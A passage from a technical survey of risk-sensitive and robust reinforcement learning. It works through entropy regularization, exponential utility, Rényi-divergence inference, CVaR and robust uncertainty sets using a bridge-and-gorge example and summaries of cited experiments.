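under every transition model in an uncertainty set, which they define through the state distributions that the models produce. The bound can be informative. For an agent that always crosses the bridge with a nominal slip probability of 0.01, take $\alpha = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and returns raised by 21, and count only home and the gorge as states. The set then covers every slip probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The bound guarantees an average of −10.2 in the original units, and the true worst case is −10.

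The guarantee has the same limitation as the earlier theorem, since it applies to a policy trained on $\log r$, not $r$. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the uncertainty set unchanged and weakens the bound. Ashlag and colleagues do not conclude that policy entropy is useless, because the bound may not be tight and policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

State entropy also changes how attractive trap states are. An agent stuck in a gorge stays in one state, so it doesn't get the large bonus that policy entropy gives for useless moves. If the gorge had hundreds of states, state entropy would reward exploring it. Even when the gorge is a single state, state entropy rewards an occasional fall because it adds to the variety of states visited.

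### Tests of state entropy

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents with a state-entropy bonus, a policy-entropy bonus or no bonus on an empty 8-by-8 grid, and then changed the grid in three ways. They also trained agents to push a puck and placed a wall in its way. For each bonus they used the highest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They tested each policy on 200 episodes and repeated the training 25 times.

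| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Long wall across the grid | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven blocks scattered over the grid | Both bonuses helped; policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Both bonuses helped; state entropy more |
| Wall between the puck and its goal | State entropy clearly best |

The results fit the theory. Small random deviations from a path are enough to get around a small block, but getting past a long wall takes a different route. In the puck task, robustness rose with the weight on state entropy, then levelled off.

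In a similar task, Eysenbach and Levine had found that policy entropy often got the puck around an obstacle. The two studies used different learning algorithms and put the obstacle in different places, so they do not directly contradict each other. The 5% rule may also have kept the temperature below the level at which policy entropy helps most.

The agents with state entropy also received some policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the effects, Ashlag and colleagues trained one of these agents for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but the agent remained about as robust. State entropy therefore seems to account for most of the robustness, at least once training has succeeded.

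State entropy is hard to estimate in practice. With $n$ trajectories in a $D$-dimensional state space, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the expected return or policy entropy. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many trajectories. Designers can reduce $D$ by measuring entropy over a few features, as Ashlag and colleagues did with the puck's two coordinates, but then they have to know which kinds of variety matter.

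Estimating entropy from too few trajectories can also reward the wrong behaviour. If each estimate uses only one trajectory, the agent gets the highest bonus for a single long detour through every cell and has no reason to vary its route between episodes. In the puck task, Ashlag and colleagues varied the number of trajectories per estimate while keeping the total at 32 per update. With four per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so testing on that task alone would not have revealed the problem.

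Neither bonus protects the agent from bad luck when its model is correct. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, there are tasks in which entropy regularization worsens the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount. Their construction resembles the bridge with a slip probability just above 0.15. A risk-neutral planner takes the road, so the worst 5% of its trips average −3. The two routes have almost the same expected return, so a MaxEnt policy at a temperature of 1 takes the bridge on about half its trips and falls on about 7.5% of all trips. The worst 5% of its trips are therefore all falls and average −20. The gap can be made arbitrarily large by deepening the gorge and raising the reward for a safe crossing to keep the expected returns equal.

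## Risk-sensitive objectives that reverse the optimism

Unlike an entropy bonus, the backup behind the exact posterior policy depends on how widely an action's returns vary. It gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, and changing a sign in the formula shifts that weight to unlucky ones.

### Exponential utility

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which converts each return into its worth to a particular person. That person prefers the option with the highest expected utility. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a certain return of 0 and a coin toss that returns 1 or −1. The expected returns are equal, but a cautious person would decline the toss.

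Exponential utility expresses this caution with a single number, the risk parameter $\eta$:

$$u(R) = \frac{1-\exp(-\eta R)}{\eta}.$$

When $\eta$ is positive, losing 1 hurts more than gaining 1 helps. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that has the same utility:

$$C_\eta(R) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log E[\exp(-\eta R)].$$

At $\eta = 1$, the coin toss has a certainty equivalent of −0.43, so the agent would pay up to 0.43 to avoid it. For small $\eta$ the formula is approximately

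$$C_\eta(R) \approx E[R] - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R].$$

A positive $\eta$ therefore penalizes variance, a negative $\eta$ rewards it, and $\eta = 0$ gives ordinary risk-neutral planning. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the certainty equivalent falls toward the worst possible return.

The approximation is poor for rare disasters. With a slip probability of 0.01, the bridge's returns have a variance of 3.96. At $\eta = 0.01$ the approximation and the exact formula both give −0.22, but at $\eta = 0.2$ the approximation gives −0.60 and the exact formula −2.15. An agent using the exact formula switches to the road near $\eta = 0.23$, while one that penalized only variance would keep crossing the bridge until $\eta$ reached 1.41.

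Exponential utility suits sequential problems because an agent can replace each later gamble with its certainty equivalent and work backwards. This gives the pessimistic backup

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log E_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[\exp(-\eta V(s'))\big].$$

Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, credit Howard and Matheson with introducing this approach to Markov decision processes in 1972. Discounting complicates it by multiplying a return $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ before the exponential is applied. The effective risk parameter therefore shrinks to $\eta\gamma^t$, and the agent plans to be less cautious later. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that researchers had largely neglected the discounted case and develops the first Q-learning-style algorithms for it.

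### An adversary who pays for bad luck

The optimistic backup was equivalent to letting the agent buy good luck. The same algebra with the opposite sign gives, for positive $\eta$,

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log E_p[\exp(-\eta V)] = \min_q\Big\{E_q[V] + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)\Big\}.$$

An imaginary adversary now chooses the transitions $q$ to hurt the agent, but incurs a penalty of $1/\eta$ for each unit of divergence from the nominal model $p$. The adversary's best choice is $q^*(s') \propto p(s')\exp(-\eta V(s'))$, which makes low-value next states more likely. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, in *Tractable Optimism*, call this adversary a "demonic" nature, in contrast to the "angelic" one that a risk-seeking agent imagines.

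The table shows the adversary's choice for the bridge at a nominal slip probability of 0.01. The score is the imagined expected return plus the adversary's penalty. The road involves no chance, so it scores −3 throughout.

| $\eta$ | Imagined chance of slipping | Imagined expected return | Adversary's payment | Score of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 7% | −1.39 | 0.77 | −0.62 |
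| 0.2 | 36% | −7.11 | 4.96 | −2.15 |
| 0.23 | 50% | −10.02 | 7.04 | −2.98 |
| 0.25 | 60% | −12.00 | 8.37 | −3.62 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | −19.91 | 9.11 | −10.80 |

The identity also gives a guarantee when the transition model is wrong. For any true transitions $q$, the expected return of crossing is at least the score minus $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)/\eta$. If the planks have rotted and the true slip probability is 0.3, the divergence is 0.78. At $\eta = 0.23$, the lower bound on the expected return is then −6.36, and the actual expected return is −6.

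However, this type of guarantee does not ensure a good choice. At $\eta = 0.187$ the adversary picks a slip probability of exactly 0.3, so the agent plans with the bridge's true risk. It still crosses, because the score adds back the adversary's divergence penalty of 4.15 and comes to −1.85. For the agent to avoid the rotten bridge, $\eta$ has to be high enough that it plans with a 50% chance of slipping. Bhole and colleagues describe an alternative that sets a fixed limit on the divergence and adds nothing back. With a limit of 0.78, the bridge would score −6 and the agent would take the road.

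### Too much caution

Suppose the gorge is deeper, so that a fall gives a return of −200 instead of −20. At a slip probability of 0.01, the expected return of crossing is −2, still better than the road. But at $\eta = 0.23$, crossing scores about −180, so the agent would accept a guaranteed return of −179 to avoid a 1% chance of −200.

When the exponential of the loss dominates, the score of crossing is roughly

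$$-200 + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{e},$$

where $e$ is again the slip probability. Making the bridge ten times safer improves the score by only 10, and at a slip probability of one in a million it is still about −140. The agent would not prefer the bridge to the road until the chance of slipping fell to about one in $10^{20}$. The exact posterior policy had the opposite fault, since its score reflected the probability of a fall but hardly its cost.

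The right $\eta$ therefore depends on the size of the losses. With the deeper gorge, the preference switches at $\eta \approx 0.004$ instead of 0.23. If a task contains both kinds of gorge, a single $\eta$ will make the agent either take too much risk near the shallow one or act with extreme caution near the deep one.

### Inference with a different divergence

Risk aversion might seem incompatible with control as inference, because conditioning on success always produces optimism. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, show that inference can produce either attitude. Like Levine, they keep the transitions fixed and look for the policy whose trajectory distribution $q$ is closest to the distribution $p^*$ conditioned on success. But they measure closeness with the Rényi divergence of order $1+\eta$:

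$$D_{1+\eta}(q,p^*) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log E_q\Big[\Big(\frac{q(\tau)}{p^*(\tau)}\Big)^{\eta}\Big], \qquad \eta > -1,\ \eta \neq 0.$$

As $\eta$ approaches zero, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to trajectories that the policy produces far more often than $p^*$ does, such as falls. For a policy that always crosses the bridge that fails half the time, the divergence is 0.8 at order 0.5, 9.4 at order 1 and 18.0 at order 1.5, so falls contribute little at low orders.

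The real transitions appear in both distributions and cancel in the ratio. What remains is a risk-sensitive objective:

$$\max_\pi\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\log E_\pi\Big[\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

This is exponential utility with $-\log \pi$ added to each reward. As $\eta$ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary MaxEnt objective.

To solve it, define $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, with $Q$ from the pessimistic backup, and let $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. If the agent follows some policy $\pi$ in state $s$ and the best policy afterwards, substitution gives a value of

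$$V(s) - D_{1+\eta}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is still a softmax. Ito and Kashima call the combination of the soft maximum and the pessimistic backup the soft Bellman equation. The risk parameter changes how the agent scores chance outcomes, and the temperature still controls how randomly it acts on those scores.

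The next table applies this to a nominal slip probability of 0.01 at a temperature of 1. It shows the average return both when the model is right and when the planks have rotted.

| $\eta$ | Probability of the bridge | Average return, model right | Average return, true slip probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 94% | −0.36 | −5.83 |
| 0.2 | 70% | −1.04 | −5.10 |
| 0.25 | 35% | −2.02 | −4.05 |
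| 0.5 | 0.04% | −3.00 | −3.00 |

Unlike a higher temperature, a higher $\eta$ changes which route looks better, so it can raise the average return above the −4.5 of a coin toss. However, the agent gives up some return when the bridge is sound.

### The exact posterior as a limit

Setting $\eta = -1$ in the pessimistic backup gives $r(s,a) + \log E[\exp V(s')]$, which is the backup of the exact posterior policy. The Rényi divergence has order zero there and depends only on which trajectories a policy could produce, so it no longer determines a unique policy. Ito and Kashima therefore take the limit as $\eta$ falls towards −1, and prove that the best policy converges to the exact posterior. In this sense, conditioning on success is risk-seeking. For the bridge that fails half the time, the policy crosses on 0.09% of trips at $\eta = 0$, 6.5% at −0.1, 83% at −0.5 and 91% in the limit.

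Ito and Kashima find that the limit moves to $-1/\alpha$ when there is a temperature $\alpha$. So a lower temperature makes the exact posterior more risk-seeking, as in the earlier bridge calculations.

When transitions are deterministic, the logarithm and the exponential in the backup cancel, so the best policy is the same for every $\eta$. A softmax policy still acts at random, so its returns vary, but the added $-\log\pi$ bonus exactly offsets this variation. Under the best policy, $Q(s,a) - \log\pi^*(a \mid s)$ equals $V(s)$ for every action, so rewards plus bonuses add up to the same total on every trajectory, and a risk-averse agent has no variation to avoid.

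Changing $\eta$ cannot stop the entropy bonus from leading an agent into a dead end in a deterministic task, such as the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues. It also gives no protection when the nominal model gives bridge failure zero probability, because the adversary can only reweight outcomes the model already allows.

Ito and Kashima also study a version that uses Rényi entropy as the bonus. The policy is still a softmax, but the state value becomes

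$$V(s) = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\log\sum_a \exp\big((1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

This version could make dead ends more attractive, even though it is meant to make the agent more cautious. In the gorge with four useless moves, the bonus per step rises from $\log 4$ to $\log 4/(1-\eta)$. At $\eta = 0.5$, the soft value of staying there doubles from 139 to 277.

*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) extends the main result to continuous time. The proof requires the noise to act through the same channels as the controls, which would exclude, for example, a crosswind on a vehicle that cannot push itself sideways. The penalty for control effort must also match the noise and the order of the divergence, so a designer cannot change the attitude to risk alone.

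For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the formula of Ito and Kashima shows how caution can break down altogether. It is the steepness formula from input inference for control (I2C) with the sign reversed:

$$P' = \frac{P}{1-\eta P\,\Sigma}.$$

With a true steepness of $P = 1$ and a noise variance of $\Sigma = 3$, the steepness the agent plans with rises to 4 at $\eta = 0.25$. At $\eta = 1/3$ it becomes infinite, and the objective gives good and bad policies the same value.

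### The pendulum experiment

Ito and Kashima turned their objective into a variant of SAC with only small changes to the standard algorithm. They trained it to swing up a pendulum of length 1.0, with $\eta$ at −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and trained ordinary SAC for comparison. They chose one policy for each setting and tested it on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5 without further training. Each test consisted of 20 trials, and each trial averaged the cost of 100 episodes.

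All the settings performed about equally well at the pendulum's original length. On longer pendulums, policies with a higher $\eta$ lost less performance, but the distribution of costs stayed nearly the same only at $\eta = 0.02$. At length 1.5, ordinary SAC produced a second cluster of high-cost episodes, and the risk-seeking policies were even less robust.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The simulated pendulum moves deterministically, so by the theorem the exact best policy is the same for every $\eta$. The differences must come from approximations in training or from chance, since only one policy was chosen per setting. For instance, SAC's bell-shaped policy usually cannot match the softmax exactly, and the remaining divergence depends on $\eta$. The usable range of $\eta$ was also narrow, because training failed above 0.03 and below −0.03.

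### Learning the adversary's model

The pendulum method never represents the adversary explicitly. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, instead learn a model of the transitions and rewards that the adversary would choose. They include rewards because earlier inference methods assumed that rewards were deterministic and so missed any risk that came from them. (Their risk parameter is $-1/\eta$. The settings below are converted to $\eta$.)

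The method, rsVAC, alternates between two updates. With the policy held fixed, it adjusts the imagined rewards and transitions towards

$$q(r \mid s,a) \propto p(r \mid s,a)\exp(-\eta r), \qquad q(s' \mid s,a) \propto p(s' \mid s,a)\exp(-\eta V(s')).$$

It then improves the policy in this imagined world, where each reward includes the adversary's penalty. For negative $\eta$, both updates raise the same objective, so with exact calculations the objective never falls from one round to the next. For positive $\eta$, one update raises the objective and the other lowers it, and Granados and colleagues acknowledge that steady improvement is no longer guaranteed.

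In large problems, one pair of neural networks estimates the real transitions and rewards, and another pair represents the imagined ones. The agent generates one imagined step from each recorded state and trains on the results with SAC or a similar algorithm. All four networks predict Gaussian distributions, so they could not represent a crossing that ends either at home or in the gorge.

For continuous tasks, Granados and colleagues also removed the adversary's divergence penalty from the value estimates, because it made training unstable and had no visible effect on the attitude to risk. On the bridge, however, removing it would make an agent with a nominal slip probability of 0.01 switch to the road at $\eta = 0.14$ instead of 0.23. The practical method is therefore more cautious than its stated objective, and behaves more like planning with a fixed limit on the divergence.

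In a small example, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 half the time, and a third gives 10 with probability 0.1. A risk-neutral agent picks the second, which has the highest average reward, 2. By the formula for the certainty equivalent, an agent instead picks the first when the risk parameter $\eta$ exceeds 0.61 and the third when $\eta$ is below −0.19.

On a grid with a cliff, the risk-seeking policy ($\eta = -1$) took the shortest path and sometimes fell. The risk-averse policy ($\eta = 2$) took a longer path and never went near the edge. Ordinary Q-learning was in between. A fall here only returned the agent to the start, with a penalty.

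In another test, the agent started in the middle of a square. Leaving through the bottom edge earned a reward of up to 100, which was higher closer to a corner. Leaving through either side brought a penalty of 100 and ended the episode. At $\eta = 0.5$ the agent mostly left through the central part of the bottom edge, where the reward was below 40. At $\eta = -0.5$ it mostly headed for the corners and risked hitting the sides.

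The largest tests used simulated robots: an inverted pendulum, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a swimmer. Granados and colleagues added random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 whenever a robot was in a certain region. They compared rsVAC with three other risk-averse methods over ten training runs of a million steps. Robots trained with rsVAC avoided the noisy region and had higher average returns than with the other methods. Robots trained with mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) also avoided the region, but their returns were lower. A test on a four-legged robot gave similar results.

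Zero-mean noise makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent, so these tests clearly reveal a preference about risk. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the noise gives a strong and frequent signal. At $\eta = 1$, each step in the noisy region lowers the certainty equivalent by 50, whereas a gorge that the agent meets once in a hundred crossings gives a much weaker signal.

### Estimating exponentials from samples

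The exponential makes rare outcomes dominate the average, so estimates from experience are erratic. Suppose an agent uses 100 crossings to estimate the bridge's score with $\eta = 0.23$, and the true slip probability is 0.01. There is a 37% chance that it never falls, which gives an estimate of 0. With one fall the estimate is −2.98, and with two it is −4.73. If the reward for a fall is −200, one fall changes the estimate from 0 to −180.

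The usual training method makes this worse. It has a neural network predict $\exp(-\eta V)$ and minimizes the squared error. Udovichenko and colleagues point out that the size of this error depends on the level of the values as well as on how wrong they are. At $\eta = 0.23$, subtracting 100 from every return multiplies the squared error by about $10^{20}$, although it changes nothing about the decision. They recommend the Itakura–Saito loss,

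$$\exp(\eta\delta) - \eta\delta - 1,$$

where $\delta$ is the predicted value minus the observed target. The certainty equivalent minimizes its average, and it depends only on $\delta$. In tests on stock trading, hedging and a combinatorial problem, it did better than the alternatives. But it still contains an exponential, so an unexpected fall of 200 produces an enormous update.

Granados and Pacheco keep the squared error but have the network predict the logarithm, and they rescale and clip the updates. They tested $\eta$ at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1 on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Their method found the best policy at all four settings, while training directly on the exponential found it at only one. In robot tasks with noisy regions, their method avoided the noise and beat an earlier exponential method every time. Its returns were comparable to MVPI's overall and better on the four-legged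 robot. They warn that these measures may not always be enough and that the risk parameter still needs tuning for each task.

### Choosing the risk parameter

A designer could choose $\eta$ by asking how large a sure loss would be acceptable to avoid a particular gamble. Someone who would accept a sure loss of at most 3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 20 has an $\eta$ of about 0.23. This value holds only for losses of that size, because it also implies accepting a sure loss of 180 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 200, which hardly anyone would do.

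Granados and colleagues choose $\eta$ automatically. The designer limits how far the imagined transitions and rewards may diverge from the real ones, and the algorithm adjusts $\eta$ until the divergence meets that limit. On the cliff grid, it reached the same $\eta$ from different starting points. Choosing the limit is also difficult, but the limit describes how wrong the model might be and doesn't depend on the units of reward.

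A negative $\eta$ can be useful during learning. In *Tractable Optimism*, Bhole and colleagues propose using one for exploration and averaging over models that fit the data so far. The agent seeks policies whose cost it cannot yet predict. They list safety as an open problem because the places an agent knows least about may be dangerous.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does not use the exponential. At a level of 5%, it is the average return over the worst 5% of outcomes, the kind of measure Gong's diffusion planner used. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of that 5%. The table compares the measures for a slip probability of 0.01. The road scores −3 by every measure.

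| Measure | Fall costs 20 | Fall costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −0.2 | −2 |
| Exponential utility, $\eta = 0.23$ | −2.98 | −180 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | −4 | −40 |

VaR at the 5% level does not reflect falls into the gorge, because their probability is below 5%. CVaR grows in proportion to the cost of a fall, so one setting works across a wider range of losses. CVaR can also be read as the expected cost when an adversary chooses the probabilities, and at the 5% level this adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. Here that raises the chance of slipping from 1% to 20%, however deep the gorge is, whereas the adversary in exponential utility raises it to almost 100% when a fall costs 200. If the planks are rotten and the true slip probability is 0.3, a designer would need a CVaR level of 3.3% or lower to cover it.

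CVaR at the 5% level is the same for a slightly dangerous bridge and a very dangerous one if more than 5% of crossings on each end in a fall, because the worst 5% are then all falls. Estimating it also wastes data, since only five of every 100 recorded trips affect the result.

CVaR can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent has to choose between the bridge and the road on only one trip in ten, and all other trips return 0. Across all trips, planning to cross has a CVaR of −0.4 and planning to take the road has a CVaR of −3, so the agent plans to cross. At the fork, crossing has a CVaR of −4 and the road −3, so it takes the road. Exponential utility would rank the two options the same way both times, which is why it allows a simple backup from one step to the next. To carry out its original CVaR plan, an agent has to remember more than its current position.

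## Planning against the worst plausible transition model

A designer who doubts the transition model can consider every model that seems plausible and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The designer has to specify how wrong the model might be, for example that the slip probability is at most 0.2, but doesn't have to choose a risk parameter.

### The robust backup

For each state and action, let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers possible. Together these make up the uncertainty set. The robust backup uses the worst of them:

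$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_{s' \sim p}[V(s')].$$

An ordinary robust planner then takes the action with the highest $Q$. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, add an entropy bonus and prove that the best policy is again a softmax, computed from these worst-case values. They also prove that repeated backups converge to a single solution with discounting, and that the result is the same whether the agent or the imaginary adversary commits first.

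For the bridge, the worst case is the highest slip probability in the set. If that probability is 0.1, the bridge scores −2 against −3 for the road, and at a temperature of 1 the policy crosses on 73% of trips. If it is 0.2, the bridge scores −4 and the policy crosses on 27%. The table also gives the average return when the bridge is sound and when the planks have rotted.

| Highest slip probability in the set | Score of the bridge | Probability of the bridge | Average return, true slip probability 0.01 | Average return, true slip probability 0.3 |
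|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.2 | 94% | −0.36 | −5.83 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 73% | −0.95 | −5.19 |
| 0.2 | −4 | 27% | −2.25 | −3.81 |
| 0.3 | −6 | 5% | −2.87 | −3.14 |

Only the set in the last row contains the rotten bridge, so only that row gives a guarantee about it. The entropy bonus still makes the agent cross the bridge on one trip in twenty.

Robust planning also affects what an observer can learn from behaviour. Mai and Jaillet point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an expert who is certain of the transitions. Suppose an expert allows for a slip probability of up to 0.2 and so crosses on 27% of trips. An observer who thinks the expert plans with a slip probability of 0.01 would infer a penalty of 400 for falling, when the true penalty is 20.

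### Why the adversary chooses separately for each action

The backup above assumes that the adversary can pick the worst transitions for one state and action without affecting what it can pick for any other. This property is called rectangularity. It makes the problem tractable because the minimum can move inside the average over actions:

$$\min_{p}\, E_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a) + E_p[V(s')]\big] = E_{a \sim \pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_p[V(s')]\Big].$$

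The agent can therefore solve a small problem for each action and work backwards, as in ordinary planning. If the adversary's choices were linked, the worst transitions in one state would depend on what it had chosen in other states.

The drawback is that the adversary can combine bad conditions that could never occur together. Suppose a route crosses two bridges. A crew has completely repaired one of them, and the other has a slip probability of 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The true risk is 0.1 either way, so the route is worth −2. A rectangular set allows both bridges to be unrepaired, which raises the worst-case risk to 0.19 and lowers the score to −3.8. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes this route on 31% of trips instead of 73%.

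A rectangular adversary may also change the mass of a drone's payload at every step, even though the real mass stays the same for the whole flight. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) that tests with parameters fixed within each episode are weaker than this kind of adversary. Lin, Fu and colleagues warn in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) that rectangular sets can be too conservative in high-dimensional problems.

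A looser version links the actions within each state but keeps the states separate. Suppose a storm has damaged two side-by-side bridges so that their slip probabilities add up to at most 0.2. If the adversary chooses for each action separately, both bridges score −4 and the agent uses one or the other on 42% of trips. If it has to divide the damage, its best choice is 0.1 each, both score −2, and the agent uses a bridge on 84% of trips. Randomizing protects the agent here, because always using the same bridge could expose it to a slip probability of 0.2, while splitting its crossings evenly exposes it to at most 0.1 on average. Mai and Jaillet prove that the best policy is still a softmax in this case, provided the set is convex and compact. Each backup takes more computation because the adversary's problem involves exponentials, but they show that the problem is still solvable in polynomial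 time.

### Traps missing from the nominal model

Designers often define the set as everything within some distance of the nominal model, and the choice of distance decides which traps the adversary can use. With KL divergence, the set is

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \{p : \mathrm{KL}(p, \hat p) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal distribution. As with exponential utility, the adversary can make a known trap more likely but can never add a new one, however large $\varepsilon$ is, because the divergence would be infinite. Total-variation distance has no such restriction, because it counts only how much probability moves.

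The next table compares a KL set with $\varepsilon = 0.43$ and a total-variation set of size 0.19. Both allow a slip probability of 0.2 when the nominal value is 0.01.

| Nominal slip probability | Highest slip probability, KL | Probability of the bridge, KL | Highest slip probability, total variation | Probability of the bridge, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.20 | 27% |
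| 0.001 | 0.11 | 68% | 0.19 | 31% |
| One in a million | 0.04 | 89% | 0.19 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0.19 | 31% |

The case in the last row can easily occur in practice. If the true slip probability is 0.2, ten recorded crossings contain no fall 11% of the time. A model that copies the recorded frequencies then assigns falling zero probability, and no KL set around it gives protection. Adding even a tiny assumed risk helps a good deal, as the row for one in a million shows, but the designer has to know the gorge is there.

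Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it is moved. An adversary limited by this distance can also add new traps, but moving the same probability to a nearby trap uses less of the allowed distance than moving it to a distant one. This requires a sensible measure of distance between states, because two positions a few centimetres apart may be on opposite sides of a cliff edge.

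### When every route might lead to a trap

In the table, only the bridge was uncertain. If the designer applies the same total-variation set to the road, the adversary can also send road travellers into the gorge with probability 0.19. The road's score then drops from −3 to −6.23, below the bridge's −4, and the agent crosses the bridge on 90% of trips, almost as often as under the nominal model.

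If the set of plausible models is large enough to include certain disaster on both routes, both score −20 and the agent chooses between them with equal probability. Worst-case planning cannot rank actions with the same worst-case score, even if one action is much more likely to go well.

In a long task, planning against the worst plausible model can make the agent act as if it were short-sighted. Suppose the nominal transitions are deterministic, rewards are never negative, and the adversary can send the agent into a trap worth 0 with probability 0.05 at each step. This risk multiplies the discount factor by 0.95, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17. The agent may then give up on a distant goal without taking any more care to choose a safe path.

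So the sets need to reflect how much the designer knows about each action. A Wasserstein set partly does this automatically if danger depends on position. Suppose the bridge is 1 metre from the bottom of the gorge, the road is 10 metres away, and the adversary may move outcomes by 0.19 metres on average. The adversary can then add 0.19 to the slip probability on the bridge but only 0.019 on the road. The road scores −3.32, and the agent crosses the bridge on 34% of trips.

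### Averaging over models

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to weight the plausible models by how likely they are. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, call this "soft-robust". Their example is a choice between founding a startup, which could lead to a fortune or bankruptcy, and taking a teaching job with low pay and almost no risk. A worst-case planner chooses the teaching job however promising the startup is.

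If slip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.3 are equally likely, the average is 0.155 and the bridge scores −3.1. The agent then crosses on 48% of trips, compared with 5% under worst-case planning. If the 0.01 model gets 90% of the weight, the agent crosses on 90% of trips. Averaging can still rank the routes when both are disastrous under one model, because that model lowers both scores by an amount that depends on its weight. But the agent is risk-neutral about which model is true, so a small chance that the bridge is rotten has little effect.

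Derman and colleagues run the agent in the nominal environment but compute its targets with the average transition model. They equate average performance across the models with performance under the average model. This holds if a new model applies at every step, but not in general if one unknown model applies throughout. Suppose an agent falls into a gorge with probability 0.01 per step under one model and 0.3 under another, and climbs out with probability 0.1 under both. In the long run it spends 9% or 75% of its time in the gorge, an average of 42%, but under the average model it would spend 61% there. Their convergence proof also assumes that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, whatever policy it follows, which rules out trap states.

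*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) uses the term differently, for an adversary who is penalized for changing the transitions, like the adversary implicit in exponential utility.

### Three perturbed simulators

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, brought the robust backup to simulated robots with continuous actions. They started from maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), which repeatedly reweights a policy towards better actions. Before training, the designer picks three versions of the simulator, for example with three different pole lengths. Each round of training then has three steps:

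1. The agent acts in the nominal simulator. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm obtains a next state from each of the three simulators and uses the lowest value as the training target. These values include a penalty for departing from the previous policy.
2. It samples several actions in each state and weights them by $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ chosen to keep the new weights close to the current policy.
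3. It trains the policy network to imitate the weighted actions.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on nine control tasks, with 30,000 episodes of training and five repetitions. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agents trained with pole lengths of 0.5, 1.9 and 2.1 metres and were tested with lengths of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. The robust agent did better than its non-robust counterpart on all nine tasks. An agent that averaged over the three simulators did better than the non-robust agent on eight tasks, but did not beat the robust agent. In a test over a wider range of changes, averaging worked best for small changes but fell behind as the changes grew.

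They also trained a simulated hand to turn a cube. The training cubes had sides of 4 to 5 centimetres, and the smallest test cubes had sides of 3 centimetres. The robust agent did better, especially with the small cubes.

The robust agent trains on more varied data, so Mankowitz and colleagues checked whether this explained the gain. On two tasks, giving the non-robust agent three times as many episodes did not help. Domain randomization, which trains on a random mixture of simulators, did clearly worse than the robust agent when given the same three simulators. On the pendulum task, it did not outperform the robust agent even with 100 simulators. The robust agents also remained competitive in the nominal environment.

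The comparison favours robust training because the nominal simulator had the smallest parameter value in the set, while the tests used larger ones. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal pole length closer to the test lengths, the non-robust agent did about as well as the robust one. The designer also knew which parameter would change, and a set of pole lengths does not cover other changes, such as a slippery floor.

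A further experiment used three models learned from recorded data instead of hand-picked simulators. Models trained on very little data gave poor results. With more data, the learned models made the agent more robust than the exact simulators did, perhaps because their small errors added variation around each next state. This advantage disappeared as the models became nearly exact.

### Learned models that disagree

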